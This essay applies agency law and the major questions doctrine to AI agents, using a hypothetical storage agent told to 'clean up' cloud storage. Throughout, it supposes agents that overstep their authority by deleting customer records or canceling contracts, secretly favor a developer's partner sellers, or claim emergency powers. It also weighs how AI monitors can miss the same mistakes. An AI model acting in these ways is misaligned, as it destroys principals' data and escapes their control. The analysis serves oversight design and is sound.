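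DeMott judges an agent's choice between readings by its fiduciary duty to be loyal to the principal's interests. An agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. This rule answers the complaint that *Chevron* rewarded agencies for finding statutes unclear. It also means the principal need not list every self-serving act the agent must avoid.

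Loyalty helps less when the agent and the principal honestly see things differently. An agent devoted to the company could still conclude that the archive was junk. Following the literal words does not always help either, because inferring what the principal wants can sometimes mean departing from an explicit instruction, as Kolt notes. If the company ordered the deletion of every file more than a year old, including the only copy of its payroll software, a loyal agent would keep that copy.

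### Implied authority and value alignment

Riedl and Desai connect implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values even when their stated objectives are incomplete. Both deal with instructions that leave things out. Developers have largely settled on training their models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The connection is fairly loose, because implied authority depends on what a particular principal wants, whereas much alignment training discourages things that hardly any principal should get, such as instructions for making a bomb. A model could do well on all three criteria and still delete the archive. Riedl and Desai do argue that alignment training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request, which is closer to what agency law requires of people. In their example of how hard that can be, someone sends an AI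 agent to buy groceries and probably wants the best price. If a bird flu outbreak has just made eggs very expensive, the agent has to weigh the cost against coming back without a staple food.

Kolt expects that simple rules, such as avoiding illegal conduct, will help AI agents, but thinks they will probably also need subtler rules of interpretation. One possibility is to give them an overarching duty of loyalty. Another is to train them to remain uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to seek clarification.

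Loyalty is one of two subjects that Riedl and Desai think computer science has neglected. In one example from Desai and Riedl, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The company behind the agent has a deal with one seller, so the agent pays that seller $350 when an identical model is available elsewhere for $300. The purchase follows the user's instruction, and the user may never find out about the cheaper phonograph. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. A storage agent from a developer that also sold storage could favor the developer's products in the same way.

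Desai and Riedl see a similar risk in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. It ranked instructions from the platform and developers above those from users, so a business could secretly instruct an agent to act against the user it appeared to serve. Desai and Riedl propose making loyalty one of the aims of alignment training.

The other neglected subject is third parties. The standard account of agents in computer science covers the agent and whoever sets its objective, but agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. If the storage agent canceled the company's contract, the provider could not see the instruction behind the message. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to disclose that they are acting for a user, so a business can decide whether to deal with them.

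### Why AI agents fit agency law badly

The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Kolt points out that the Restatement limits this position to the present and cites only one article in support, and legal scholars remain divided.

Desai and Riedl use agency law only as an analogy and think it would be a mistake to equate software with human agents. The legal relationship requires mutual consent, which software can't give. The law also relies on consequences to control agents' behavior. A human agent who exceeds an authorized budget may have to pay the difference, and a disloyal one can lose pay or owe punitive damages, but these penalties don't deter software. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which penalties wouldn't fix. Developers could in principle build AI agents that cared about their own money,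 but Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, observes that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

Treating AI agents as legal agents could also help their users avoid responsibility. Under agency law, a principal is generally not liable for acts outside both the agent's actual authority and its apparent authority, which is the authority outsiders reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, also quoted by Kolt, concludes that agency law stops being useful just when an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline made a related argument, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the claim.

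These are good reasons not to apply the rules on consent, punishment and liability to AI agents, but they are weaker reasons to reject the rule of interpretation. "Reasonably believed" seems to require a mind, but the objective part of the test doesn't. A supervisor can ask what a competent agent with the same information would have inferred, whether or not the software believes anything. The pressure to be careful doesn't carry over, though. A human assistant who might have to pay the extra $50 has a reason to hesitate, whereas an AI agent's caution has to come from its training or from outside checks.

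Desai and Riedl are optimistic about outside checks, at least in online commerce. In another of their examples, an AI agent tries to buy a rare book after a price war between two sellers' pricing programs has pushed it to $24 million. The card company declines the purchase because it exceeds the user's credit limit, so nobody has to interpret the user's instruction to prevent the mistake. But the card company would have approved the overpriced phonograph, which cost less than the user's maximum. The storage company could bar the agent from deleting any files, but then the agent couldn't remove the temporary ones either. If the company allowed deletion only in some folders, the agent would still have to judge what was worth keeping there.

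### The archive with a second reader

To find the best reading, the storage agent should consider the whole instruction and whatever else it can learn about the company, including its retention policies and what it has done with old archives. Without evidence that the company no longer needs its customer records, the agent should infer that the company wants to keep them, even though "clean up" could reasonably cover deleting them. A memo scheduling the archive for deletion that month would change the best reading.

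A separate reviewer is useful because an agent that has misjudged its authority may not realize it. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 doubtful steps and is mistaken about its authority in ten of them. A reviewer who catches eight of those mistakes lets two through. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly blocks nine of the 90 steps the agent was authorized to take. The review is still worthwhile if the eight mistakes would have destroyed records, but probably not if they would only have put logs in the wrong class of storage.

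The benefit depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the agent. Kolt sees promise in using AI agents to monitor other AI agents, because people may not keep up with the agents' speed and scale, but warns that the monitors are open to the same risks. A second copy of the model that proposed deleting the archive might read "clean up" in the same way and catch only two of the ten mistakes. A person or a differently trained model is more likely to notice the other eight. It would also help if the reviewer formed an opinion before reading the agent's explanation, and then weighed that explanation on its merits.

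The reviewer has to look for the company's meaning too. A supervisor who likes tidy accounts might mistake that preference for the best reading, or overrule the agent's choice of storage class when the company had left it open. *Loper Bright* places the same limit on judges, who must respect any choice that Congress gave an agency.

Even when the agent and the supervisor both read the instruction well, the best reading is only the most likely one. Suppose they agree there is a 60 percent chance the company wants the archive deleted. Following the best reading means deleting it, despite a 40 percent chance of destroying records the company wanted to keep. A slightly lower storage bill would hardly justify that risk.

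## The case for clear permission before large actions

The company could require the AI agent to have clear permission before large actions, such as permanently deleting the archive. A best reading that is only 60 percent likely to be right would not be enough. For ordinary steps, the agent would still follow the most likely meaning of its instructions.

Courts hold government agencies to a similar rule, the major questions doctrine.

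### How the doctrine works

The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) describes the analysis in two steps. A court first asks whether the case is extraordinary, given how much power the agency is claiming, whether it has ever claimed that power before, and how much is at stake economically and politically. Usually the case is not, and the court reads the statute in the usual way. If it is, a plausible reading isn't enough, and the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization". An unclear statute then counts against the agency, whereas under *Chevron* it counted in the agency's favor.

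The Court gave two reasons. The first is the separation of powers, since the Constitution makes Congress the lawmaker. The second is that, in practice, legislators rarely grant enormous powers in vague or modest words.

The idea goes back at least to *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates "drugs", which its statute defined to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine seems to fit, and the FDA issued rules restricting tobacco sales to minors. The Court set them aside by five votes to four. As the law professor Ronald Levin recounts in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, the majority reasoned that the FDA had to ensure that products were safe and effective, and tobacco could never be safe. The majority also noted that the FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco,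 and that Congress had passed its own labeling laws on that understanding. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was confident that Congress had not handed over so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

*West Virginia* concerned a section of the Clean Air Act under which the EPA sets emission limits for power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". For four decades the EPA had based such limits on equipment and practices that made individual plants run more cleanly. Its Clean Power Plan of 2015 instead based them on moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar, so that coal's share would fall from 38 to 27 percent by 2030. No device would have let a coal plant meet the new limits, so its owner would have had to run it less or subsidize cleaner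 competitors.

The Supreme Court considered this extraordinary because the EPA had found a new power in a little-used section, Congress had repeatedly rejected similar schemes, and the EPA had admitted that understanding the whole electricity system took expertise it had not traditionally needed. The Court looked for clear authorization and found none, since almost anything can be called a "system". It did not decide what the phrase does cover. Under this doctrine, a judge who finds that the words don't clearly grant the power doesn't have to work out their best reading.

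The EPA had already applied the doctrine to itself in 2019, when it repealed the Clean Power Plan under a new administration on the ground that Congress had not clearly authorized the plan. An appeals court rejected that argument, but the Supreme Court later accepted it. Both delegates and reviewers can therefore apply the test, although the EPA used it to undo an earlier administration's policy, not to restrain a plan of its own.

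In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The HEROES Act let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs during a national emergency, and the Secretary cited the COVID-19 pandemic. Six justices held that neither verb covered canceling debt on that scale. The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine*, notes that the majority thought the text alone ruled out the plan and offered the major questions doctrine as an additional ground. Justice Kagan wrote for the three dissenters that Congress had authorized relief for borrowers in an emergency and that the Court was exceeding its own role.

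### Losing deference or losing the case

Sunstein (2021), in *There Are Two "Major Questions" Doctrines*, found two rules under one name in the earlier cases. The weak version only takes away *Chevron* deference, so the court interprets the statute for itself and the agency may still win. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), which concerned health insurance tax credits worth billions of dollars a year, the Court refused to defer to the Internal Revenue Service but agreed with its interpretation.

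Under the strong version, an agency loses if its only authority is an ambiguous statute. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the EPA had read "air pollutant" so broadly that its permit requirements would have extended to millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings. The Court called that reading unreasonable because it would transform the EPA's power without clear authorization. Sunstein traces the two versions to different passages in *Brown & Williamson*.

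Sunstein finds the weak version fairly easy to defend. Congress may well want an agency to settle technical details, but it is less likely to want the agency to decide whether its own power has grown enormously. The strong version rests on the more controversial claim that large changes should come only from a deliberate decision by Congress. This version draws on the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that Congress may not give away its lawmaking power.

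*Loper Bright* has since made the weak version largely redundant, because courts no longer defer to agencies on any question of law. A supervisor at the storage company who looks for the best reading of the instructions is already following the weak version, because they give the agent's opinion no special authority. But that supervisor might still approve the deletion at 60 percent confidence. Under the strong version, the archive stays until the company clearly authorizes its deletion.

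### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lists nine things a President may do about foreign property after declaring an emergency. For example, the President may "investigate", "block", "regulate" or "prohibit" various transactions, including importation. In 2025 President Trump relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

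Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that the statute does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and the other five joined its analysis of the text. The statute mentions neither tariffs nor duties. When Congress lets Presidents impose tariffs, it says so and usually adds limits, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day time limit. The government could not name any statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax.

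Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part in which Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary because the tariffs failed under an ordinary reading of the statute. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and would have upheld the tariffs. They accept the doctrine but thought that Congress had been clear enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

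Gorsuch and Barrett joined the same opinion but interpret the major questions doctrine differently. Gorsuch considers it a clear-statement rule that protects Congress and can defeat an otherwise natural reading of a statute. He traces it to old rules about corporations and private agents. Barrett treats the size of the claimed power as part of the context in which people understand words. For example, a babysitter told to "make sure the kids have fun" would not normally take that as permission to book an overnight trip. Barrett would accept less explicit signs of permission than Gorsuch would, and she objects to setting aside a statute's most natural reading.

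In The Regulatory Review, Levin concludes that Barrett's support for the doctrine now looks "nominal at best". He finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the result would have been different without the doctrine, and he expects it to matter less than once seemed likely.

However, the case may be a poor test of the doctrine's value because, as Kavanaugh points out, the doctrine makes a difference only when an ordinary reading would favor the government. Likewise, the storage company needs a special rule to protect the archive if the best reading permits deletion at 60 percent, but not to stop its agent from canceling the storage contract, which an ordinary reading already rules out.

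### Four clues and two answers

Kavanaugh and Gorsuch agree that Congress doesn't have to use particular words. To judge whether a general phrase is clear enough, they both look at whether the power is newly claimed, how officials read the statute in the past, whether the power fits the delegate's expertise, and whether the wording is indirect. They applied these clues to the same tariffs.

Kavanaugh did not consider the power new, because President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971 and government lawyers later defended it under an older statute that contained the same words. Gorsuch replied that this was the only such use in the 85 years since Congress first enacted those words. Kavanaugh also said that no administration was known to have read the words to exclude tariffs. Gorsuch thought it more significant that no earlier President had used the 1977 statute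 to impose even a 1 percent duty on one product from one country.

They agreed about expertise, since Presidents often deal with tariffs. By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, had lost in 2021 after it halted evictions nationwide to slow the spread of COVID-19.

The clue about wording comes from an old remark that Congress does not hide elephants in mouseholes, meaning that it does not grant vast powers in minor provisions. Kavanaugh answered that the provision was not minor, because it granted a central power in a major emergency statute. Gorsuch agreed that it was not minor, but he thought that a very broad word could be as unclear as an obscure one.

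Kavanaugh counted all four clues in the President's favor, while Gorsuch counted three against him. Both have long supported the doctrine, so their disagreement suggests that an AI agent may not be able to rely on a checklist to decide whether its permission is clear. Gorsuch also warns that the list is not exhaustive and that satisfying one clue does not guarantee the outcome.

The archive is an easier case, at least if the agent has never deleted customer records before. "Clean up" is a broad phrase, nobody at the company has taken it to cover customer records, and the agent knows more about storage than about audits. All four clues point against deletion. If the company had deleted a similar archive last spring, Kavanaugh might treat that as an established practice, but Gorsuch would probably say one deletion is not enough.

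Kavanaugh also thought it absurd that a President could ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. Roberts answered that a tariff is different in kind because it raises revenue. His point is useful for AI agents, which may wrongly infer permission for a mild step from permission for a harsh one. A company that lets its agent suspend any customer's account has not also authorized it to charge customers a fee, even if most of them would rather pay than lose the account.

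### Protecting the principal's role

Gorsuch describes the doctrine as "pro-Congress". The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and a delegate that finds a vast power in a vague phrase makes a decision that belongs to the legislature.

The storage company has no such constitution and can hand its agent almost any decision, so the legal argument for the doctrine doesn't apply. But the company still has an interest in making its largest decisions itself, and it probably has rules about who may make them. The person who typed "clean up our cloud storage" might be a junior engineer with no authority to destroy customer records. Requiring clear permission would then protect the company from the engineer's loose wording as well as from the agent's reading of it.

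The company also avoids the main objection to Gorsuch's version, which is that courts impose clear-statement rules on a legislature that never asked for them. If the Constitution permits Congress to give a power away, Barrett asks, "who are we to get in the way?" A company that adopts such a rule sets it for its own agent and can drop it whenever it likes. A developer that trains the rule into every agent it sells is in a position more like the courts', because its customers did not choose the rule. Still, a customer can usually satisfy it by typing one more sentence, whereas Congress has to pass a law.

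### Delegates who gain from loose wording

Gorsuch's second argument is that resourceful officials have strong incentives to exploit any doubt in a statute. The founders, he writes, "understood that men are not angels". He adds that even officials who don't want power answer to Presidents who do.

An AI agent could cause the same trouble without wanting power. A trained tendency to delete too much would be enough, and like the officials, the agent answers to someone else, in this case a developer with commercial interests. A clear-permission rule is worthwhile even if nobody has proved that a particular agent has this bias, because under the rule vague wording can't justify a large step, whatever the agent's reason for favoring that reading.

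The rule doesn't prevent a steady bias in the small steps, so the supervisor would still have to review those in bulk. Someone also has to decide which steps count as large, and if the agent decides, its bias can affect that judgment too.

### Power that is easy to take back

Congress can have great difficulty taking back a power once a court has read a statute to grant it. The President can veto a bill to do so, and overriding a veto requires two thirds of both houses. Gorsuch asks what President would give up the power to tax imports at will. Kavanaugh is less worried, noting that Congress sometimes amends or repeals broad grants and that either house can refuse to fund a President's plans.

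Gorsuch himself says the problem is smaller for private principals than for Congress, because a principal whose agent oversteps can fix it "prospectively" by withdrawing the agent's authority. The storage company can do so in seconds by revoking the agent's password or switching the agent off. This seems to remove one of the main reasons for the doctrine.

But withdrawing authority only prevents further mistakes and doesn't undo earlier ones. A President's power over tariffs might have been almost impossible to take back, but the government can repay the money it collected, even if the refunds are complicated. The company, by contrast, can revoke its agent's authority immediately but can never recover the records if there is no backup.

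Whether an AI agent needs clear permission, then, should depend mainly on whether the principal could undo the step, and less on how much money or data it involves. Moving ten terabytes of logs to cheaper storage is a big operation, but the company can reverse it next week. Deleting one small file is permanent if that file holds the only key to the company's encrypted backups. A rule based on size alone would require permission to move the logs but not to delete the key.

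Reversing a step can be slow or expensive, so the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. An off switch also protects only the company that uses it. The same model may be working for thousands of other companies, and if it reads "clean up" too broadly for one, it will probably do so for more.

### Principals who delegate broadly on purpose

In her dissent in *West Virginia*, Kagan objected that broad wording is often deliberate. Legislators know there is much they can't foresee, so they give an expert agency general powers to deal with new problems, including large ones, as they arise. In her view, a court that demands specific permission for anything new and large defeats the purpose of the delegation.

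The Washington Legal Foundation (2022) compared Kagan's picture of Congress with the majority's in *West Virginia*. Kagan describes legislators who know their limits and leave room for others, while Roberts describes legislators who keep the hard choices for themselves. Roberts wrote only that the Court "presumes" Congress wants to decide major matters, which the foundation took as an admission that the justices were relying on a fiction. Neither picture can be true of every statute. Sunstein suggests looking at the words Congress chose. By using a term such as "unreasonable risk", Congress invites an agency to adapt to new circumstances, and he thinks the agency's power can then legitimately grow a great deal.

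Gorsuch agrees with Kagan that few written instructions anticipate everything and that principals draft broadly for that reason. But he thinks broad drafting also gives delegates their chance to exploit the wording, so courts should read it strictly when the claimed power is extraordinary.

Kagan's point is at least as strong for AI agents, which people increasingly leave to work alone for hours. Suppose the storage agent discovers at two in the morning that anyone on the internet can read the customer archive, and its instructions don't mention access settings. An agent that needed specific permission for every important step would leave the records exposed until the office opened. A rule based on reversibility would work better, because the agent could close public access at once and the company could reopen it in the morning.

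In some emergencies, acting and doing nothing both cause harm that can't be undone. If an intruder is copying customer data through the company's live website, the agent can take the site down and lose a night's sales, or leave it up and let the copying continue. A rule that treats inaction as the safe default could easily lead the agent to the wrong choice, so the company would do better to decide beforehand what the agent may shut down.

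Letting the agent claim wider powers whenever it judges a situation urgent would be risky. The government argued in both *Nebraska* and *Learning Resources* that courts should read emergency statutes generously. Roberts refused, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The first emergency that a President declared under the 1977 statute, over the hostage crisis in Iran, is still in force more than four decades later. An AI agent that could widen its own authority by declaring an emergency would have a reason to find emergencies. Letting it take only reversible measures and alert someone avoids most of that problem.

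Kagan also objected in 2026 that a good ordinary reading already includes "a modicum of common sense" about how principals delegate. On that view, an agent that understood its company well would leave the archive alone without any special rule. That may often be true, but a sensible agent could still conclude that the company probably wants the deletion. Even if common sense changed the 60 percent estimate, the remaining doubt would still carry a risk of harm.

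### Levin's criticisms

Levin argues that the doctrine fails even on the Court's own terms, because the Court built it by overstating its earlier decisions. About nine tenths of *Brown & Williamson* is ordinary argument about the statute, and the opinion announced no clear-statement rule. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), another case that *West Virginia* cites, the Federal Communications Commission had relied on its power to "modify" requirements when it excused most long-distance telephone companies from filing their rates. Justice Scalia rejected this mainly because "modify" means to change moderately. Roberts replied in *West Virginia* that the Court had plainly said in *Brown & Williamson* that courts might hesitate, in extraordinary cases, over readings they would normally accept.

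The dispute over precedents matters to judges, but a company can adopt a sensible rule without precedents. Levin raises a more basic objection to the constitutional argument. He argues that if the Constitution forbids agencies to make law, it should forbid small rules as well as large ones, so the separation of powers can't explain why only major questions need clear permission. Unlike the Court, the storage company can answer this objection without a theory of legislative power. It can treat the archive differently from the temporary files because losing the archive would do more harm and be permanent.

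Levin also doubts that Congress can do what the doctrine expects of it. A polarized Congress rarely settles large questions, so sending a question back may mean that nobody answers it. In the case of tobacco, the wait lasted nine years. Sunstein similarly writes that the strong version may force Congress to decide, "but what if Congress is highly unlikely to respond"? Defenders reply that a democracy should wait for its legislature, even a slow one. Critics answer that waiting also does harm, for instance when pollution continues in the meantime.

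Most companies can answer a question faster than Congress can. But a manager who ignores messages for weeks has much the same effect as a deadlocked Congress, turning a rule requiring clear permission into a prohibition. Whether this matters depends on what happens during the wait. Keeping the archive for another month costs a little money and leaves old customer records at risk of theft, which is usually acceptable for the sake of being sure. With an expiring contract or an unpatched server, a month's silence could do far more harm than a mistake.

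Levin's remaining complaint is that the Court's criteria for a major question look arbitrary. Tying the rule to reversibility makes it somewhat more definite but doesn't fully answer his complaint.

### The archive under a clear-permission rule

For an AI agent, the rule would roughly be that it may take a step the company could not undo only if an instruction names the step or plainly includes it. A probable reading of the instruction would not be enough. Without a clear instruction, the agent would leave things as they are, report what it left undone and why, and carry on with the rest of the job.

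The instruction "Clean up our cloud storage and bring the bill down" does not clearly permit an agent to destroy customer records, so the agent should keep the customer archive. "Delete the customer archive" would be enough. A company retention schedule that orders the deletion of customer records after two years would also be enough, because the permission can come from another document and needs no special words.

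"Delete everything nobody has opened in two years" is a harder case. It orders deletion, and the archive fits its description of what to delete. Barrett's approach would probably allow the deletion unless something else suggested that the company wanted the records. Gorsuch, who distrusts general words as a source of extraordinary powers, might want the instruction to mention customer records. His approach seems better for this archive, because deleting it is final and asking takes a minute. But if the agent applied his approach to every old file, the company could hardly give general instructions.

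A later review can't restore the archive, so either the agent has to apply the test before it acts, or the storage system has to block the deletion until a person approves it.

Following the rule need not cost much. Suppose the archive costs $200 a month now and would cost $20 in the cheapest class of storage. The agent may move it there without special permission, because the company can move it back. The company keeps its records and its monthly bill falls by $180. If it did want the archive deleted, it pays $20 a month until someone says so.

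## How private agency law treats unusual powers

In the nineteenth century, English and American courts applied a similar rule to private agents. Justice Gorsuch collected several of the cases in his concurrence to the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff decision. Because they involved private agents, such as a whiskey salesman and a mine manager, the judges were protecting the person who had delegated the power, not a legislature. These cases are a closer model for an AI agent that works for a user or a company than a dispute over the powers of Congress is.

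### Principal powers and incidental powers

The old law divided an agent's powers into two kinds. "Principal" powers were the main things the agent was appointed to do, such as selling a house. (The word does not refer here to the principal who gives the orders.) "Incidental" powers were the means of doing them, such as advertising the house. The agent had a principal power only if the document expressly granted it, but that grant automatically included the incidental powers.

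Robe (2026), in *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine*, quotes the standard statement of the rule from an 1839 treatise by Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story: an agent had the authority "given in terms" and whatever was "necessary and proper for carrying the authority so given into full effect". "Necessary" powers included indispensable ones, but also those whose absence would seriously impair the main power and those that customarily went with it. An incidental power had to be less important than the power it served, and it could not amount to a separate subject.

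Listing files and comparing prices are clearly incidental to the storage agent's cleanup. Canceling the storage contract is not, because it is a bigger step than the cleanup itself. Deleting the customer archive is harder to classify. It is one way to clean up, but deciding which customer records the company keeps looks like a separate subject.

Story was writing about formal documents, especially powers of attorney, in which one person authorizes another to act for them. Courts read these strictly because their formality suggested that the principal had drafted them carefully and included everything they intended. Few people write messages to an AI agent that carefully, so the reasoning applies better to a company's written policy for its agents than to an instruction like "clean up our cloud storage".

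### Debts, whiskey and a mine

In *Attwood v. Munnings*, an English case of 1827, a man had signed a power of attorney that let his agent act "generally for him and in his name" and do whatever was "requisite, expedient, and advisable" in his affairs, as he could himself if he were there. The agent accepted certain debts on his behalf, but the court held that the agent had no authority to do so because the document, though very broad, did not expressly grant that power. American courts took up the case, and in 1849 the Court of Appeals of South Carolina quoted it alongside Story's rule when interpreting a power of attorney over notes at a bank.

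People give AI agents much the same authority when they write "do whatever you need to". Under *Attwood*, those words would let the storage agent choose its tools and the order of its work, but would not let it destroy the archive unless the principal added a line allowing that.

In *Palmer v. Hatch*, decided by the Supreme Court of Missouri in 1870, an agent's instructions were the closest to a short prompt. Whiskey dealers sent a man named Richardson through the country to sell for them, with only a printed price card as instruction. In July 1867 he sold some casks and promised the buyers that the dealers would cover any loss if the government seized the whiskey over earlier violations of the revenue laws. The government seized it for allegedly unpaid taxes and later released it. The buyers sued the dealers for what they had spent contesting the seizure.

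The court accepted that a salesman may use the usual means of making a sale, including a promise that the goods are sound. But Richardson had made an "unusual and extraordinary" promise to protect the buyers even against a groundless seizure. His authority to sell did not cover that promise, so the buyers lost.

The judges considered whether sellers normally made such promises, not how much money was involved. An ordinary promise of quality could have cost the dealers more than this one did if every cask had been bad, and Richardson could still have made it. A capable model probably knows a lot about what is normal in its line of work. Moving old logs to cheaper storage is routine, but canceling the provider's contract during a cleanup is not. Custom is a less reliable guide to whether the model should delete the archive, because administrators do delete old archives to save money.

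In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of an English mine borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with a sudden crisis. The court applied the rule despite the emergency. It held that he had no authority to borrow, because borrowing was not part of the usual way of running a mine and nobody had expressly allowed it.

Some authorities were less strict. In *Section 52 Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, part of an old American law manual for general readers, Putney writes that an agent with general authority has both the right and the duty to take extraordinary steps in an emergency when the principal is not at hand. The extra authority ends with the emergency. Maritime law similarly let a ship's master borrow on the owner's credit if there was no time to contact the owner.

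These rules conflict less if they depend on whether the agent could reach the principal. A ship's master in a distant port might have waited months for an answer, while a mine manager could presumably have sent a letter. Most AI agents can send a message in seconds, although the reply may not come until morning. A company that wants its agent to have emergency powers, even if only for reversible steps, could follow the older law by requiring the agent to try to reach someone first and by ending the powers as soon as somebody answers.

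### Powers that could ruin the principal

Courts were especially reluctant to imply a power to borrow, because it could leave a principal with ruinous debts. The earliest example Robe found is an 1815 Massachusetts case about a hat company. The company's agent had express power to buy and sell goods, and the court had to decide whether the agent could also authorize sub-agents to buy on credit. The court thought such a power "may be dangerous". It reasoned that the company had put its confidence in one agent, so committing its whole interest to "a multitude of inferior agents" would be unreasonable. That worry applies directly to AI agents, which can start dozens of other agents and give them their own passwords.

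By the end of the nineteenth century, the rule limiting an agent's power to borrow was well established. New York's highest court required in 1887 that the power be "practically indispensable". The official report of the Privy Council's *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant, Limited and the Quebec Bank* (1893) states that "Power to Borrow must be express". Floyd Mechem, the leading American writer on agency law, wrote in 1914 that such a dangerous power must be granted expressly or follow inevitably from the nature of the job.

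This is stricter than Story's test. Robe describes an intermediate group of powers that are useful enough for a court to imply ordinarily, but so dangerous that it should imply them only if the agent could not do the job without them. Deleting the archive seems to belong in this group, because it would help with the cleanup but isn't necessary for it. Mechem's rule also covered agents appointed informally, so it fits a typed instruction better than the rule for formal documents does.

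Courts treated gifts similarly. In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd*, which reached the House of Lords in 1929, an agent with a power of attorney wrote checks on the principal's bank account to pay his own debts. The Lords held that an agent without a clear power to do so cannot give away the principal's property, to himself or to anyone else. The agent's permission to use the account therefore did not extend to paying his own debts. Similarly, permission to share files with colleagues does not give an AI agent general permission to share them with outsiders.

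In disputes over debts and warranties, a court could protect the principal afterward by finding that the agent had no authority. The principal then did not have to pay, and the loss fell on the lender or buyer, who could have asked to see the agent's authority beforehand. A court cannot shift the loss this way when an AI agent deletes its principal's archive, because no outsider is involved.

Public law had its own version of the principle. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), the English Secretary of State had issued a warrant to seize an author's papers in a seditious libel investigation. Lord Camden ruled the seizure unlawful, reasoning that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive". He was protecting a subject from the government rather than a principal from an agent. Under this principle, the clarity required rises with the extent of the power, with no fixed line between main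 and incidental powers. This treats middling steps more fairly than a fixed line would, but an AI agent following it would have to estimate both how large a step was and how clear its permission was.

### Whether the major questions doctrine descends from this rule

Robe argues that a similar rule governed public bodies, beginning with American towns. Nineteenth-century courts regarded a town as an agent of the state, with only the powers that the legislature had given it. Judge John Dillon wrote that a town had the powers granted "in express words", those fairly implied in them, and those indispensable to its purposes. Courts were to resolve any reasonable doubt against the town. Robe finds this rule virtually identical to Story's sentence about powers of attorney. Robe then uses research by Louis Capozzi to trace the rule to early government agencies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission.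 In 1897, the Supreme Court rejected the Commission's claim that it had an implied power to set future railroad rates.

One of Gorsuch's examples shows how strictly courts could read a town's powers. The charter of Cahaba, Alabama, expressly allowed the town to license liquor sales, and the town charged $1,000 for a license. In 1857 a court held that a fee that high was really a ban, which the charter did not authorize. By the same logic, a storage agent with permission to shorten how long the company keeps its logs could not set that time to zero.

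The matching words suggest but don't prove that the public rules came from private agency law. "Necessary and proper" was a common phrase in legal documents of the time, so judges could have used it for towns without borrowing from private law. Robe concedes that two of the main treatises on statutes and government agencies appeared about a century after the founding, and that someone still needs to look for earlier evidence. The fallback argument is that the public rules, even if they arose separately, show that courts expected clear grants of important powers. The legal scholar Ilan Wurman makes a more modest claim, that agency law is one example of how people ordinarily speak when they hand over important decisions.

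The legal scholar Robert Natelson accepts that the doctrine has old roots but thinks Gorsuch was wrong to cite one 1786 case as evidence. In that case, a knife makers' company had seized a member's forks without express power to do so. Natelson argues that corporate agents had no incidental authority at that time, so the case can't show where courts drew the line between incidental and extraordinary powers.

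Samuel Bray and Paul Miller raise the more basic objection that the founders were speaking figuratively when they called officials the agents of the people, and were not importing the rules of private law. Robe answers that the Supreme Court drew on agency law in 1928 to explain why Congress may not give away its lawmaking power. But Robe accepts that public delegation can raise due process and separation-of-powers questions that private delegation does not.

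*The President as Agent* (Collins 2026) draws a distinction that is useful to the storage company whichever side is right about the history. It treats the major questions doctrine as a check on an agent who carries out instructions unfaithfully, and the nondelegation doctrine as a check on a principal who gives too little guidance. A strict rule for the storage agent deals only with the first problem, so the engineer who typed nine words still has to learn to give fuller instructions.

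### Lists in modern statutes

State legislatures have since turned part of the old rule into lists of acts that an agent may perform only with a specific grant of authority, so broad words like those in *Attwood* are not enough. Many states have adopted a model statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, that contains such a list. The acts listed in the Utah Code's version, *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), include creating or revoking a trust, making a gift, changing who will inherit an account, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else.

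Lawyers call these unusual powers "hot powers". Chamberlain (2023), in *Don't Get Burned*, warns people in Colorado that an agent's authority to make gifts or change beneficiaries can inadvertently bring the principal's assets into the agent's own taxable estate. A permission the agent doesn't need can therefore do harm even if the agent never uses it. A company faces a comparable risk with an AI agent, because an intruder who takes over the agent gets every permission it holds.

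Under Section 751.031 of the Texas Estates Code, even an agent with express power to make gifts may not use it to acquire the principal's property, unless the agent is a close relative or the document granting the power allows it.

Whether a power belongs on a list of this kind doesn't depend on the size of the transaction. Under the Uniform Act, an agent with general authority over real estate can sell the principal's house, but can give away a painting only if the grant specifically says so. The sale is much larger, but it leaves the principal with the money. Robe suggests a similar approach for government agencies, as a fallback to a single doctrine for everything important. Courts would require clear statements only for categories of power that they have long treated as consequential.

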